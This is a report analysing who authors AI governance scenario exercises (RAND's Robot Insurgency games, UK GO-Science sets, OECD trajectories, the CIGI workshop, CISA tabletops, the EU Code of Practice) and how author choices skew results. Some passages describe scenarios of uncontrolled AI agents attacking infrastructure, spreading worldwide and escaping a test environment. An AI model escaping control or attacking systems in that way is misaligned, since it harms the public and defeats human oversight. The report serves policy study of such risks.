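# Who writes the scenarios in AI governance exercises, and whether independent authors reduce bias

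## What is a scenario exercise, and what does its author decide?

A scenario is a written account of a possible course of events. Organisations use scenarios to test plans and explore choices. A scenario is a prediction only if its authors say it is. Armed forces, oil companies and emergency services have used scenarios for decades. Governments, AI companies and research institutes now write them about advanced AI, on subjects such as the theft of a model from a laboratory or an AI race between the United States and China. A scenario exercise is a session in which people decide what they would do as the events of a scenario unfold.

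A scenario's author may well work for the organisation whose plans or conduct the scenario tests. That organisation, which might be an AI company or a ministry, is called the responding party. It knows its own systems better than outsiders do, but it also has reasons to prefer a test it can pass. This raises a concern about skew, which is a consistent lean, as opposed to random error, in what scenarios include, leave out or treat as likely. Judging whether outside authors would lean less requires knowing what an author controls.

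### The main forms

In a single detailed forecast, the author follows one line of events, often year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, wrote one about AI in 2021, *What 2026 looks like*, which covers computing power, technical advances and the incentives of institutions.

Some scenario exercises describe a set of contrasting futures instead of a single storyline. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI systems that do AI research bring rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In one ending, AI progress stalls and AI becomes a cheap, useful, local tool. In another, a research collective removes the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and ransomware spreads.

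A tabletop exercise is a scenario exercise in the form of a guided discussion, usually over a few hours. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the standard American version in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). A facilitator presents an event, the players talk through a list of problems, and someone records the proposed changes to plans. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the situation stays constant in a basic tabletop. More elaborate tabletops move through several turns. FEMA reserves the word "game" for exercises in which teams play under rules and their moves have consequences. A wargame is a military game of this type.

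AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also write risk scenarios before they release a model. A risk scenario, which researchers often call a threat model, describes how the model could lead to serious harm, including who uses it, which step it makes easier, and what happens next. Staff can then test whether the model can do that step and whether the safeguards hold, but they may not test for a harm that nobody has put in a scenario. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, noted that Anthropic had designed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, around two threat models: misuse, and models that act and copy themselves on their own. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

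### Roles, and three kinds of independence

The sponsor orders the exercise, usually pays for it, and wants something from it. The author, whom wargamers call the designer, writes the scenario and its supporting material. Players make the decisions, and a referee, which may be a person, a panel or a computer model, determines the results of their moves. The party responding to the players need not be in the room.

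*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which the scenario's writers, funder, players and responding party were clearly separate. Five researchers, funded by the US National Science Foundation, wrote a three-part scenario about AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of environmental and population samples for germs. The players were scientists, security analysts, policy experts and government staff. They acted in turn as advisers to the Department of Defense, as attackers, and as the officials who would put the system into use. The responding party was the government agency that would run such a system, which the players only represented.

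One organisation often holds several roles in an exercise. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, a study of how professional military games fail, warn that problems can arise when a participant has more than one role. One reason is that the participant may already know the scenario. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tells organisers to give its *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) to facilitators and evaluators but not to players, because it contains information about the scenario. In an organisation that writes, plays and evaluates its own exercise, some staff have to withhold that information from their colleagues.

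An independent author neither has to respond to the scenario nor answers to those who do. Independence can be organisational (the author works outside the responding party's chain of command), financial (the author's pay and next contract do not depend on that party), or intellectual (the author does not share its assumptions). Each is a matter of degree, and an author can have one kind without the others. For example, a consultancy that hopes for repeat business has its own management but little financial independence. A retired executive may no longer report to the old firm or depend on it for money, but still share its assumptions.

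Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, comes closest to a working rule. He was a research professor at the US Naval War College, and his "witches" are the game director's own boss, the senior players and the sponsor, all of whom can distort a game's design. To remove the conflict of interest, he would ensure that the director has no career stake in the outcome, funding that the sponsor does not control, and superiors who back the director in a dispute. These organisational and financial remedies do not address one of the three risk factors he borrows from research on scientific fraud, which is that the culprits thought they already knew the answer. His evidence is his own experience, and he belongs to the profession whose authority he is defending, but the incidents he reports are specific.

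### The author's seven decisions

An exercise starts with a question, which the sponsor usually helps choose. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while narrow ones produce specific hypotheses. A question skews the exercise when it already contains an answer. For example, "How fast can we contain a stolen model?" assumes that somebody noticed the theft. Downes-Martin complains of sponsors who already have a conclusion they want to advocate. He also once learned from a sponsor, in front of the sponsor's staff, that the staff had given him the wrong top priority. Batalis and colleagues add that exercises that cover only risks can lead people to dismiss a useful technology too early, and that exercises that cover only benefits can understate its weaknesses.

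Next the author chooses variables, the features of the world that differ between scenarios. Everything else stays fixed, and players will rarely question it. The usual method is to choose two variables, give each two extreme values, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination by hand for at most about four to six variables. Hua and Belfield, who studied EU competition law under different AI futures, had five variables with 486 combinations, and mostly examined the variables separately. This approach misses how variables interact. For example, short timelines may look bad on average but still be welcome if AI turns out to be easy to control.

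An author with a large set of possible scenarios has to leave some out. In another study that Convergence Analysis reviews, Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer method to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the experts' forecasts. Anything that all the experts overlooked was unlikely to appear in those four. An author may also drop a combination because it is impossible, unlikely or dull, or because the list is too long, and a reader who sees only the finished set cannot tell which reason applied.

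The author then sets the starting facts: the date, what the technology can do, and what the responding party has already noticed. FEMA tells planners to take the threat from a risk assessment, which may be the organisation's own. This keeps the exercise relevant, but a danger missing from the assessment will probably be missing from the exercise too. The starting facts also go out of date. The Centre for Future Generations finalised the content of its scenario set in April 2025, so anyone who uses it in late 2026 will start from facts about eighteen months old.

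The options a scenario offers players matter as much as its events. If players can only choose between "patch the model" and "warn customers", nobody will withdraw the model. Batalis and colleagues left parts of their misuse session open. Some groups lost time arguing over what to focus on, but the organisers thought the most valuable ideas came from those discussions. Players acting as attackers found that the AI tools in question would hardly help anyone design a pathogen and would complicate the attack. They turned instead to corrupting the data, so that false alarms would hide a real attack. If the organisers had offered only pathogen-design attacks, they would have missed this. Insiders also helped, as when policy experts pointed out that one promising proposal needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario did not have. The workshop had no comparison group, so these are the organisers'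 impressions.

In the later turns, the author decides how far the players' choices change what happens. Large exercises use a timed list of scripted events, which controllers introduce so that, as FEMA explains, every objective is covered. If the author scripts a rescue in turn three, the players' mistake in turn two has no consequences. Pressure to change the design can also come during the game. Downes-Martin watched a senior officer and the sponsor's representative overrule the game director and change the design during play, which deprived the sponsor of information the game was meant to collect.

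The author also decides how to measure success, and should do so early. FEMA wants evaluation measures in place before the scenario, because they shape it. In its model objective, city staff receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes. They could meet that objective even if no resident understood the message. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for advanced AI, contains a broader set of measures for exercises with AI laboratories: time to triage, uptake of mitigations, how long a compromise lasts, and the quality of disclosure. A responding party that chose only time to triage could score well by triaging quickly but incorrectly.

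Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided a game can realistically serve them. They accept that winning support for a military doctrine could be such an objective. A game can therefore be healthy by their definition even if it is heavily skewed, and they say that a healthy game may have harmful side effects.

### Why events rarely settle the matter

Forecasters can be scored on their accuracy. When they give a probability *p* to each of many clearly defined events happening by a set date, their Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis cites a score of 0.207 for one set of yes-or-no AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which is modestly better than 0.25.

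Most scenarios can't be scored with the formula because their authors state no probability. In a set of contrasting futures, nearly all will fail to happen even if nobody made an error. Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. Ten independent details, each 80% likely, have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. A good scenario may also prevent the event it describes. If a company reads about a theft and fixes the lock, the absence of a theft doesn't count against the author. A single detailed forecast is a partial exception because readers can check each claim, although they still have to agree on which claims count.

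Hulme and Dessai (2008), in *Predicting, deciding, learning*, faced the same difficulty with the UK's national climate scenarios of 1991 to 2002. They asked whether the future turned out as envisaged, but also whether good decisions followed and whether people learned anything. Comparisons between scenario authors mostly have to rely on indirect measures like the last two, and four are in common use.

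Coverage is the share of the relevant possibilities that a set of scenarios includes, and it can only be measured against a list that somebody wrote. Severity is how far a scenario's demands exceed what the responding party can handle. FEMA wants scenarios to be "plausible, realistic, and challenging" so that participants can meet the objectives, and an author could easily read that as a limit on severity. Plausibility is whether informed people find the events credible, so it depends on who is asked. Insiders, for example, may find their own failure hard to believe. Usefulness is whether the scenario improves decisions or understanding. It is probably the best of the four and the hardest to observe, because nobody sees what the same people would have decided without the scenario.

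### A worked example: 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its method in enough detail for outsiders to see which variables it left out. It cut 25 candidate variables to nine, each with a yes or no value: economically useful AI agents; automated AI research; guardrails against misuse; scalable alignment (a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer check the work); a narrow US lead over China; a clear front-runner; powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download; an escalating US–China rivalry; and a multilateral safety agreement. It dropped the variable for whether a leading company crosses its own safety threshold without the promised protections. CFG reasoned that this affects outcomes mainly through other variables, but none of the nine directly covers developers' conduct.

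Nine yes-or-no variables give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG then printed four exclusions.

| Combination, in CFG's notation | Reason CFG gives |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | Alignment is a less critical concern without automated research |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead cannot coexist without an agreement |
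| Powerful open-weight models, no guardrails | Cases with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| US–China arms race, no automated AI research | Governments would not escalate without the gains from automated research |

CFG does not say how many combinations these rules leave, so the count here is this report's own, and it assumes that the printed exclusions are the only ones. Automated research, alignment and the US–China rivalry can be set in eight ways. The rules allow all four with automated research but only one without it (alignment solved, no arms race), which leaves five. Front-runner, US lead and agreement can also be set in eight ways, and the rules exclude one, which leaves seven. Open-weight models and guardrails lose one of four, which leaves three. No rule restricts useful agents, so both values remain. This gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. Without the exclusion on open-weight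 models there would be 5 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 280, so that rule removes a quarter of them.

CFG says it left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy and the list had to stay manageable. It acknowledges that the missing case is not unlikely. The notation seems to contradict this explanation. CFG defines a zero for guardrails as a failure to prevent large-scale misuse, so the printed rule removes the cases that CFG meant to keep. The count is the same whether one follows the rule or the explanation.

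The rule about front-runners has a similar problem. CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than a year in its table of variables, but describes a lead of at least a year when it explains the rule. Under the table's definition, a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead can coexist only if the front-runner is not American. The rule would then remove futures without an agreement in which a non-American developer leads everyone else by at least a year and the best American developer leads the best Chinese one by less than a year. A European ministry might want to consider such a future.

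After applying these rules, CFG used its judgement to group the remaining combinations into ten narratives, then revised them in response to reviewers' comments. For instance, it added an ending without open war to the arms-race scenario. CFG chose not to attach likelihoods to the scenarios, although it states in the published set that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely. Readers who see strong open-weight models mainly alongside ransomware may still mistake an editorial choice for a finding about open models. No AI developer wrote the scenarios, and CFG kept people with direct industry affiliations out of its expert group.

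## Who has written the scenarios used to plan for advanced AI?

Research institutes and government bodies wrote the best-documented scenarios for advanced AI. AI companies mostly took part as experts, players or hosts, except in the exercises that developers write for themselves. None of the exercises below compared scenarios by different authors, so they provide no direct evidence on whether independent authors write less biased scenarios than responding parties do. A reader can still check how much of each exercise's conclusions was already in its scenario, and how much influence the responding parties had over the text.

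### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, runs a series of games about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as people. RAND expects US policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and it designed the games to find out what officials would need in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025.

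Each game lasts two hours and takes 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In these four runs they played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. RAND wrote the scenario for both turns in advance. In each turn an expert briefed the players, who asked questions, discussed courses of action and made a recommendation.

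In turn one, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In turn two, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

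The RAND team chose to emphasize loss of control over AI because the risk might be very large, even though nobody knows what form it would take. That is a fair reason to rehearse such a crisis, but the four runs provide no evidence about how likely it is.

Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 player places, according to a count based on RAND's summary of participants. Current or former US officials filled the other 17. The analysts all played in the first three runs, where they made up 33 of the 39 players, and the fourth run had 11 officials and no analysts. Most of the people who tried out the scenario in the first three runs therefore shared a profession with the people who wrote it.

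Several of the main findings follow closely from the script. The authors withheld the attacker's identity, and players in every run wanted a way to trace the attack quickly. The authors also wrote a rogue AI that stayed silent, and players wanted to understand its motives. In RAND's synopsis of turn one, the government struggles to attribute the attack and considers military options to deter hostile states and shutting down digital systems. The capabilities players asked for included attribution, deterrence options and targeted shutdowns.

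RAND's way of recording the games has a similar effect. Notetakers looked for key issues, desired capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared response plans), and also recorded needs that the discussion only implied. This method would produce a list of things to build from almost any crisis. A player who thought the crisis could not happen as written would have had less effect on the results.

Other findings are better evidence of how the players thought, because nothing in the published synopsis prompts them. Players saw that they could hardly mobilise against China over Taiwan while working closely with China against a rogue AI, so a wrong guess about the attacker would be damaging. In two runs, some players wanted the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. One group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably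 have compromised telecommunications, so officials might struggle to coordinate any response.

The officials in the fourth run shared the main demands of the earlier, analyst-heavy groups, so the mix of players probably did not produce those demands. But all four groups faced nearly the same text, with small changes that RAND made to sharpen the discussion, so their agreement could come from the scenario as easily as from the problem it describes. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can trace the attack quickly, or in which infrastructure is better protected. If the players' priorities changed a great deal in those runs, that would show how much the original scenario had determined them.

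RAND has also synthesised 26 games, run between June 2025 and February 2026, that used five other scenarios, such as Cyber Surprise, European Energy and Remote Control. In all five, advances in AGI outpace governance. Players could therefore suggest what governments should do after falling behind, but the scenarios ruled out the possibility that governments had kept up.

The script determined even more of the outcome in seven games about "societal warfare" in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the script, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. One takeaway is that hostile messages succeed because the target population already distrusts government and AI firms, not because the messages convince anyone. The players, who included former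 federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, all acted as policymakers, so no one could observe how a public would react. The takeaway may be right, but it is the players' opinion about why the campaign succeeded, and that success was written into the script.

RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency runs and the 26 games out of its operating income and gifts. The donors it names for both are DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It also names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a donor for Robot Insurgency. RAND says that it initiated the research itself and that donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

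No AI developer is on either list, although some donors may hold investments in one. The statement about influence does not cover the choice of subject, and donors to a centre for the geopolitics of AGI can expect scenarios in which AGI matters without editing them. But RAND paid for the societal warfare games from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts, and those games start from much the same premise, that AGI might arrive before governments are ready. The premise therefore seems to come from RAND's research programme more than from particular donors.

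### Who plays the AI developer?

AI developers would have to respond to most of these crises, but other people usually decide how they behave in the scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns.

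In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appears, and the government loses its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

The officials concluded that governments need their own technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. The scenario made that conclusion hard to avoid, because it gave them no trustworthy way to assess the model, only the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account. AISI, one of the organisations behind the exercise, also had an interest in the conclusion because evaluating models is its job. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but a real developer in the room might have offered evidence that the officials could check, or refused to, and they would have learned from either response.

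The same scenario includes a detail that a government writing about itself might have left out. The state had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance. The officials had to weigh that embarrassment as well as the criminals' attacks.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses its policies and research investments without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

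Only four of the 43 games were for groups from AI companies. Others were for university courses, think tanks, charities and student groups, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Most of the games included some players with expert knowledge of AI, but the people who played the companies seldom came as a group from a real AI company.

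The three facilitators whose lessons the paper reports also helped design the game. They acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none of the games, led the sessions in which they listed and grouped their lessons. The paper describes him as independent, but he co-wrote it, and the facilitators supplied all the answers. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the lessons are probably from memory.

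One of those lessons is that technology companies generally race, and that they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The designers wanted to model race-like conditions and raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and they gave each team victory conditions, so the race was almost a premise of the game. The neglect of safety is more informative because teams could have chosen differently, but it mostly shows what outsiders think a company would do.

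AI companies represented themselves in two exercises that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran in 2024, one hosted by Microsoft and the other by Scale AI. CISA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the participants. According to CISA, both exercises helped refine its playbook for AI security incidents, which covers the companies' own cooperation with government. It is less clear who wrote the scenarios. *Thoughts*, Lucas's notes as a participant in one exercise, praises the way CISA ran it but does not name the scenario's author.

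According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the series was meant to look beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents and find opportunities to share information. Lucas thought "information sharing" framed the problem too broadly. Organisations may already have channels but not use them because the risks of sharing seem greater than the benefits. An exercise that looks for missing channels could easily miss this reluctance.

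Lucas also doubted that an AI security incident differs much from an ordinary one, and expected existing procedures in each field to adapt. Other participants disagreed, telling the news site Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The people who would have to respond thus disagreed about an assumption behind the whole series, which an author who consulted only one of them might not have noticed.

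### Scenario sets for governments

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first wrote AI scenarios in 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains five. GO-Science chose five uncertain factors, such as how capable AI becomes and who controls it, and combined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and policymaking, so industry may have had some influence over which scenarios were chosen. GO-Science warns that it worked quickly and may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

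GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign future. It wanted departments to use the scenarios to test new policies, so it assumed that the UK government would introduce none. Most of the experts it spoke to thought that government would have to act to control the risks and secure the benefits. GO-Science made its reasoning public, and testing a policy does require a problem for the policy to address. But the scenarios cannot be evidence that policy is needed, because GO-Science used that belief to choose them.

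The omission may also have affected what the public said. GO-Science commissioned a research company, Thinks, to discuss the five scenarios with members of the public, who put safety first and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. It is hard to draw conclusions about public opinion from this without knowing what they would have said about a set that included a benign future.

GO-Science published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026, with help from AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It again has five scenarios. One of them, Augmented Growth, was included to balance risks with opportunities. In it, allies agree on safety standards, AI creates many new jobs, and the economy booms. The set still assumes no policy intervention by the UK government.

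Under this assumption, other governments act in the scenarios, for instance by restricting trade or racing to build more powerful systems, but the UK government, which is both the author and a responding party, introduces no policies. The scenarios therefore cannot include a badly designed British regulation or a public investment that props up an unsafe product. GO-Science has a sound reason for the rule, and nothing suggests that it wanted to spare the government embarrassment. Still, a reader worried about insider authors would look for this kind of gap, and the FlowGPT scenario shows that an author can fill it.

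Governments also contributed to the four trajectories published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. OECD staff drafted the paper with input from nine national delegations and an expert group whose three chairs came from IBM, the German Chancellery and the University of California, Berkeley.

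Notes from the OECD (2025) on a meeting of that group show what the experts changed. The chair from the German Chancellery proposed four levels of AI capability, from a plateau to a transformative advance. Several experts objected that the levels followed a single line and left out economics, geopolitics and governance. Others wanted narrow limits so that the scenarios would be rigorous and comparable. The meeting reached a compromise to describe technical capability first and add the context later. Experts also questioned the target year of 2035. The finished paper uses 2030 instead, but its levels still follow a single line.

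The proposal at the meeting also included an assessment of how likely each scenario was, but the finished paper assigns no probabilities and concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four. Because the scenarios range from no progress to AI that surpasses people, they can hardly turn out to be wrong, but they also give a ministry little help in deciding what to prepare for first.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank where both then worked, held it jointly with Canada's Privy Council Office, the part of government that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper beforehand and could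 comment on a draft of the final report.

The scenarios combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers. The workshop used five of the 30 possible combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme futures because these are more challenging and usually more neglected. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, but its participants had spent the day on scenarios weighted towards such futures.

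Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue, without relying on the workshop, that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify having plans, because the consequences would be so large. A critic could dispute the probability, the stakes, or whether planning now would help, but the selection of scenarios does not settle any of these questions.

The Canadian case is weak evidence against the idea that responding parties always soften a scenario. Officials co-hosted the workshop and commented on the draft report, and the most extreme futures stayed in. But the officials had less reason to object, because the workshop explored possible futures and did not test a plan they had to defend.

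Cass-Beggs and da Mota judged that less capable systems would be easier to control, so they kept only controllable versions of the futures that fall short of AGI. Their selection rules therefore excluded from the Canadian set a future that RAND began to rehearse at about the same time. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, uncontrolled agents attack within about a year, in a world whose technology has changed little since 2025.

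### What say did the responding parties have?

| Exercise | Date | Author | Funder or host | Players or contributors | Responding parties' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | From spring 2025 | Smith and colleagues at RAND | RAND's income and gifts | 33 analysts, 17 current or former US officials | Officials played a text that RAND wrote |
| Five-scenario series | June 2025 to February 2026 | RAND | RAND's income and gifts | Players in 26 games | Players responded to RAND's scenarios |
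| Societal warfare | June 2025 to April 2026 | RAND | RAND's own resources | Former officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers | Former officials played |
| FlowGPT | Report in July 2026 | RAND Europe, AISI and Mila | Joint programme of the three | 15 to 20 senior officials per country | Officials played; the developer was fictional |
| Intelligence Rising | September 2020 to July 2024 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, with other designers | Client fees for 22 games; others free | Students, researchers, think tanks, companies | AI company groups played four games |
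| First UK set | 2023 | GO-Science | UK government | More than 70 experts | Government wrote the text; industry advised |
| Second UK set | June 2026 | GO-Science, with AISI and the science department | UK government | Experts from government, academia and industry | Government wrote the text; industry advised |
| Four trajectories | February 2026 | Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD | OECD | Nine delegations and outside experts | Governments and an IBM co-chair advised |
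| Ottawa workshop | March 2025 | Cass-Beggs and da Mota at CIGI | CIGI and the Privy Council Office | About 30 officials, researchers and industry staff | Government co-hosted; participants commented on the report |
| AI security incidents | 2024 | CISA ran the series | CISA; Microsoft and Scale AI hosted | AI and security companies, government agencies | Companies hosted and played |

Only the two British sets were clearly written by a responding party. In the other cases, responding parties mostly gave advice or took part as players. Players have little control over the text. Advisers can change more, as the OECD's new target year shows, but they usually start from someone else's framing.

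The authors also have ties to one another, so agreement between their scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. AISI helped to develop both the FlowGPT exercises and the second British set, and Hobbs and colleagues thank one of its experts. They also thank Stephen Clare, who helped write the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the report on the FlowGPT exercises, which drew on the safety report's 2026 edition. GO-Science cites both the safety report and the OECD paper. Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, and he and da Mota cite the OECD paper and AI 2027, a detailed forecast by independent writers. If these authors all overlook the same thing, a ministry will not discover it by reading another of their scenario sets.

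The closest thing to a comparison of authors is unplanned. The OECD paper and the second British set, from GO-Science, both describe AI in 2030, but their slowest scenarios differ. In the OECD's, AI stays at roughly its level in October 2025, when the authors stopped collecting evidence. In GO-Science's, AI becomes substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026. A department that used only the British set would not test its plans against a halt in progress. The two teams may have judged the evidence differently, or the later team may have seen several more months of progress. The documents do not show which explanation is right.

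To compare authors properly, researchers would ask two teams to write scenarios from the same question and starting facts, with one team inside the responding party and the other outside it. Similar groups would then play both scenarios, and judges who did not know who wrote each one would score the results against the same list of dangers. RAND's format would suit this, since a game takes only two hours and RAND already repeats scenarios with different groups. So far RAND has varied the players and made small changes to the text, but has not compared authors.

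## What scenarios do AI developers write for themselves?

AI developers often rehearse crises in private, so outsiders learn about the scenarios mainly from company documents and people who talk to journalists. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, including a public and political revolt. The Lebanese news site Ya Libnan reprinted the story as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026).

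According to Axios, the executives expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down financial services, internet access, power or water. A swarm of AI agents might escape from a company's internal test environment, or someone might find an unexpected way to misuse a model already available. The planners work through worst cases, but they concentrate on educating members of Congress. They think regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

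OpenAI has confirmed only a small part of this. A spokesperson said the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The political subject of the exercises, the focus on Congress and the forecast of six to twelve months all come from people Axios did not name. People who take part in a private exercise often cannot discuss it openly, so these sources may well be right, but readers can't tell how many there were, or whether they had attended an exercise or only heard about one.

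NDTV, Digital Trends (*AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*) and Tom's Hardware (*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*) all relied on Axios, so their coverage adds no confirmation. Digital Trends also changed a detail. As an example of the damage one person can do, Axios described a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from South Korean bank customers, but Digital Trends wrote that "rogue AI agents" hit the banks.

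If the Axios account is right, the executives rehearse for a severe attack, one that cuts off power or water, but they start after the attack and practice handling the reaction to it. Players therefore have little reason to ask which of their company's own decisions could have prevented it.

The story also gives several reasons why a crackdown would be hard. Congress may lack the expertise, slowing AI infrastructure construction could damage a fragile economy, and many harmful models are already free to download. These may all be true, but they are also arguments against strict regulation of developers. It isn't clear how many came from the planners rather than Axios. OpenAI may also run other exercises about prevention, so the story is weak evidence of what its programme as a whole leaves out.

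### The duty to write scenarios in Europe

Developers that offer the most capable models in the European Union also have a legal reason to write scenarios. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms that could spread from such models through society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as the default way to demonstrate compliance with duties that took effect on 2 August 2025.

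Measure 2.2 of the Code requires signatories to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. The measure sets no minimum number or severity, and it does not require an outside author.

A company first lists the risks its model could create. It must consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It then analyses the risks to decide which are systemic. It must also include four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. After writing the scenarios, the company gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

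Independent authors therefore chose some of the subjects, but the responding parties write the scenarios. The European Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Their list includes cyberattacks, so a company can't ignore the subject. But it could still write only about criminals who misuse its model and leave out attacks by its own agents.

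The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, as well as the company's own tests. A company is exempt from external testing if the model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Some industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

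This requirement covers tests of the model, not reviews of the scenarios. Suppose a company writes a scenario in which a criminal uses its model to break into a hospital. Outside evaluators could correctly find that the model can't do this. But their finding wouldn't show whether the model might attack somebody during its own testing, which could be the more serious danger. Skilled evaluators might think of that danger themselves, but the Code does not give them a role in writing the company's scenarios.

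The scenarios feed into a company's safety framework, the document that defines which dangers trigger which safeguards. Under the Code, a framework must divide each risk into tiers, justify them, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Even a serious danger may trigger no safeguard if it fits none of the tiers, so a developer that writes the tiers also decides much of what it must later respond to.

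Outsiders have some influence over the framework. Companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They must reassess it at least every twelve months after releasing a model, and sooner if a serious incident involving their own or a similar model suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. They must also describe "whether" outside actors, including governments, influence decisions to develop or release a model, so a company could apparently comply by stating that none do.

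### What reviewers disputed in Anthropic's reports

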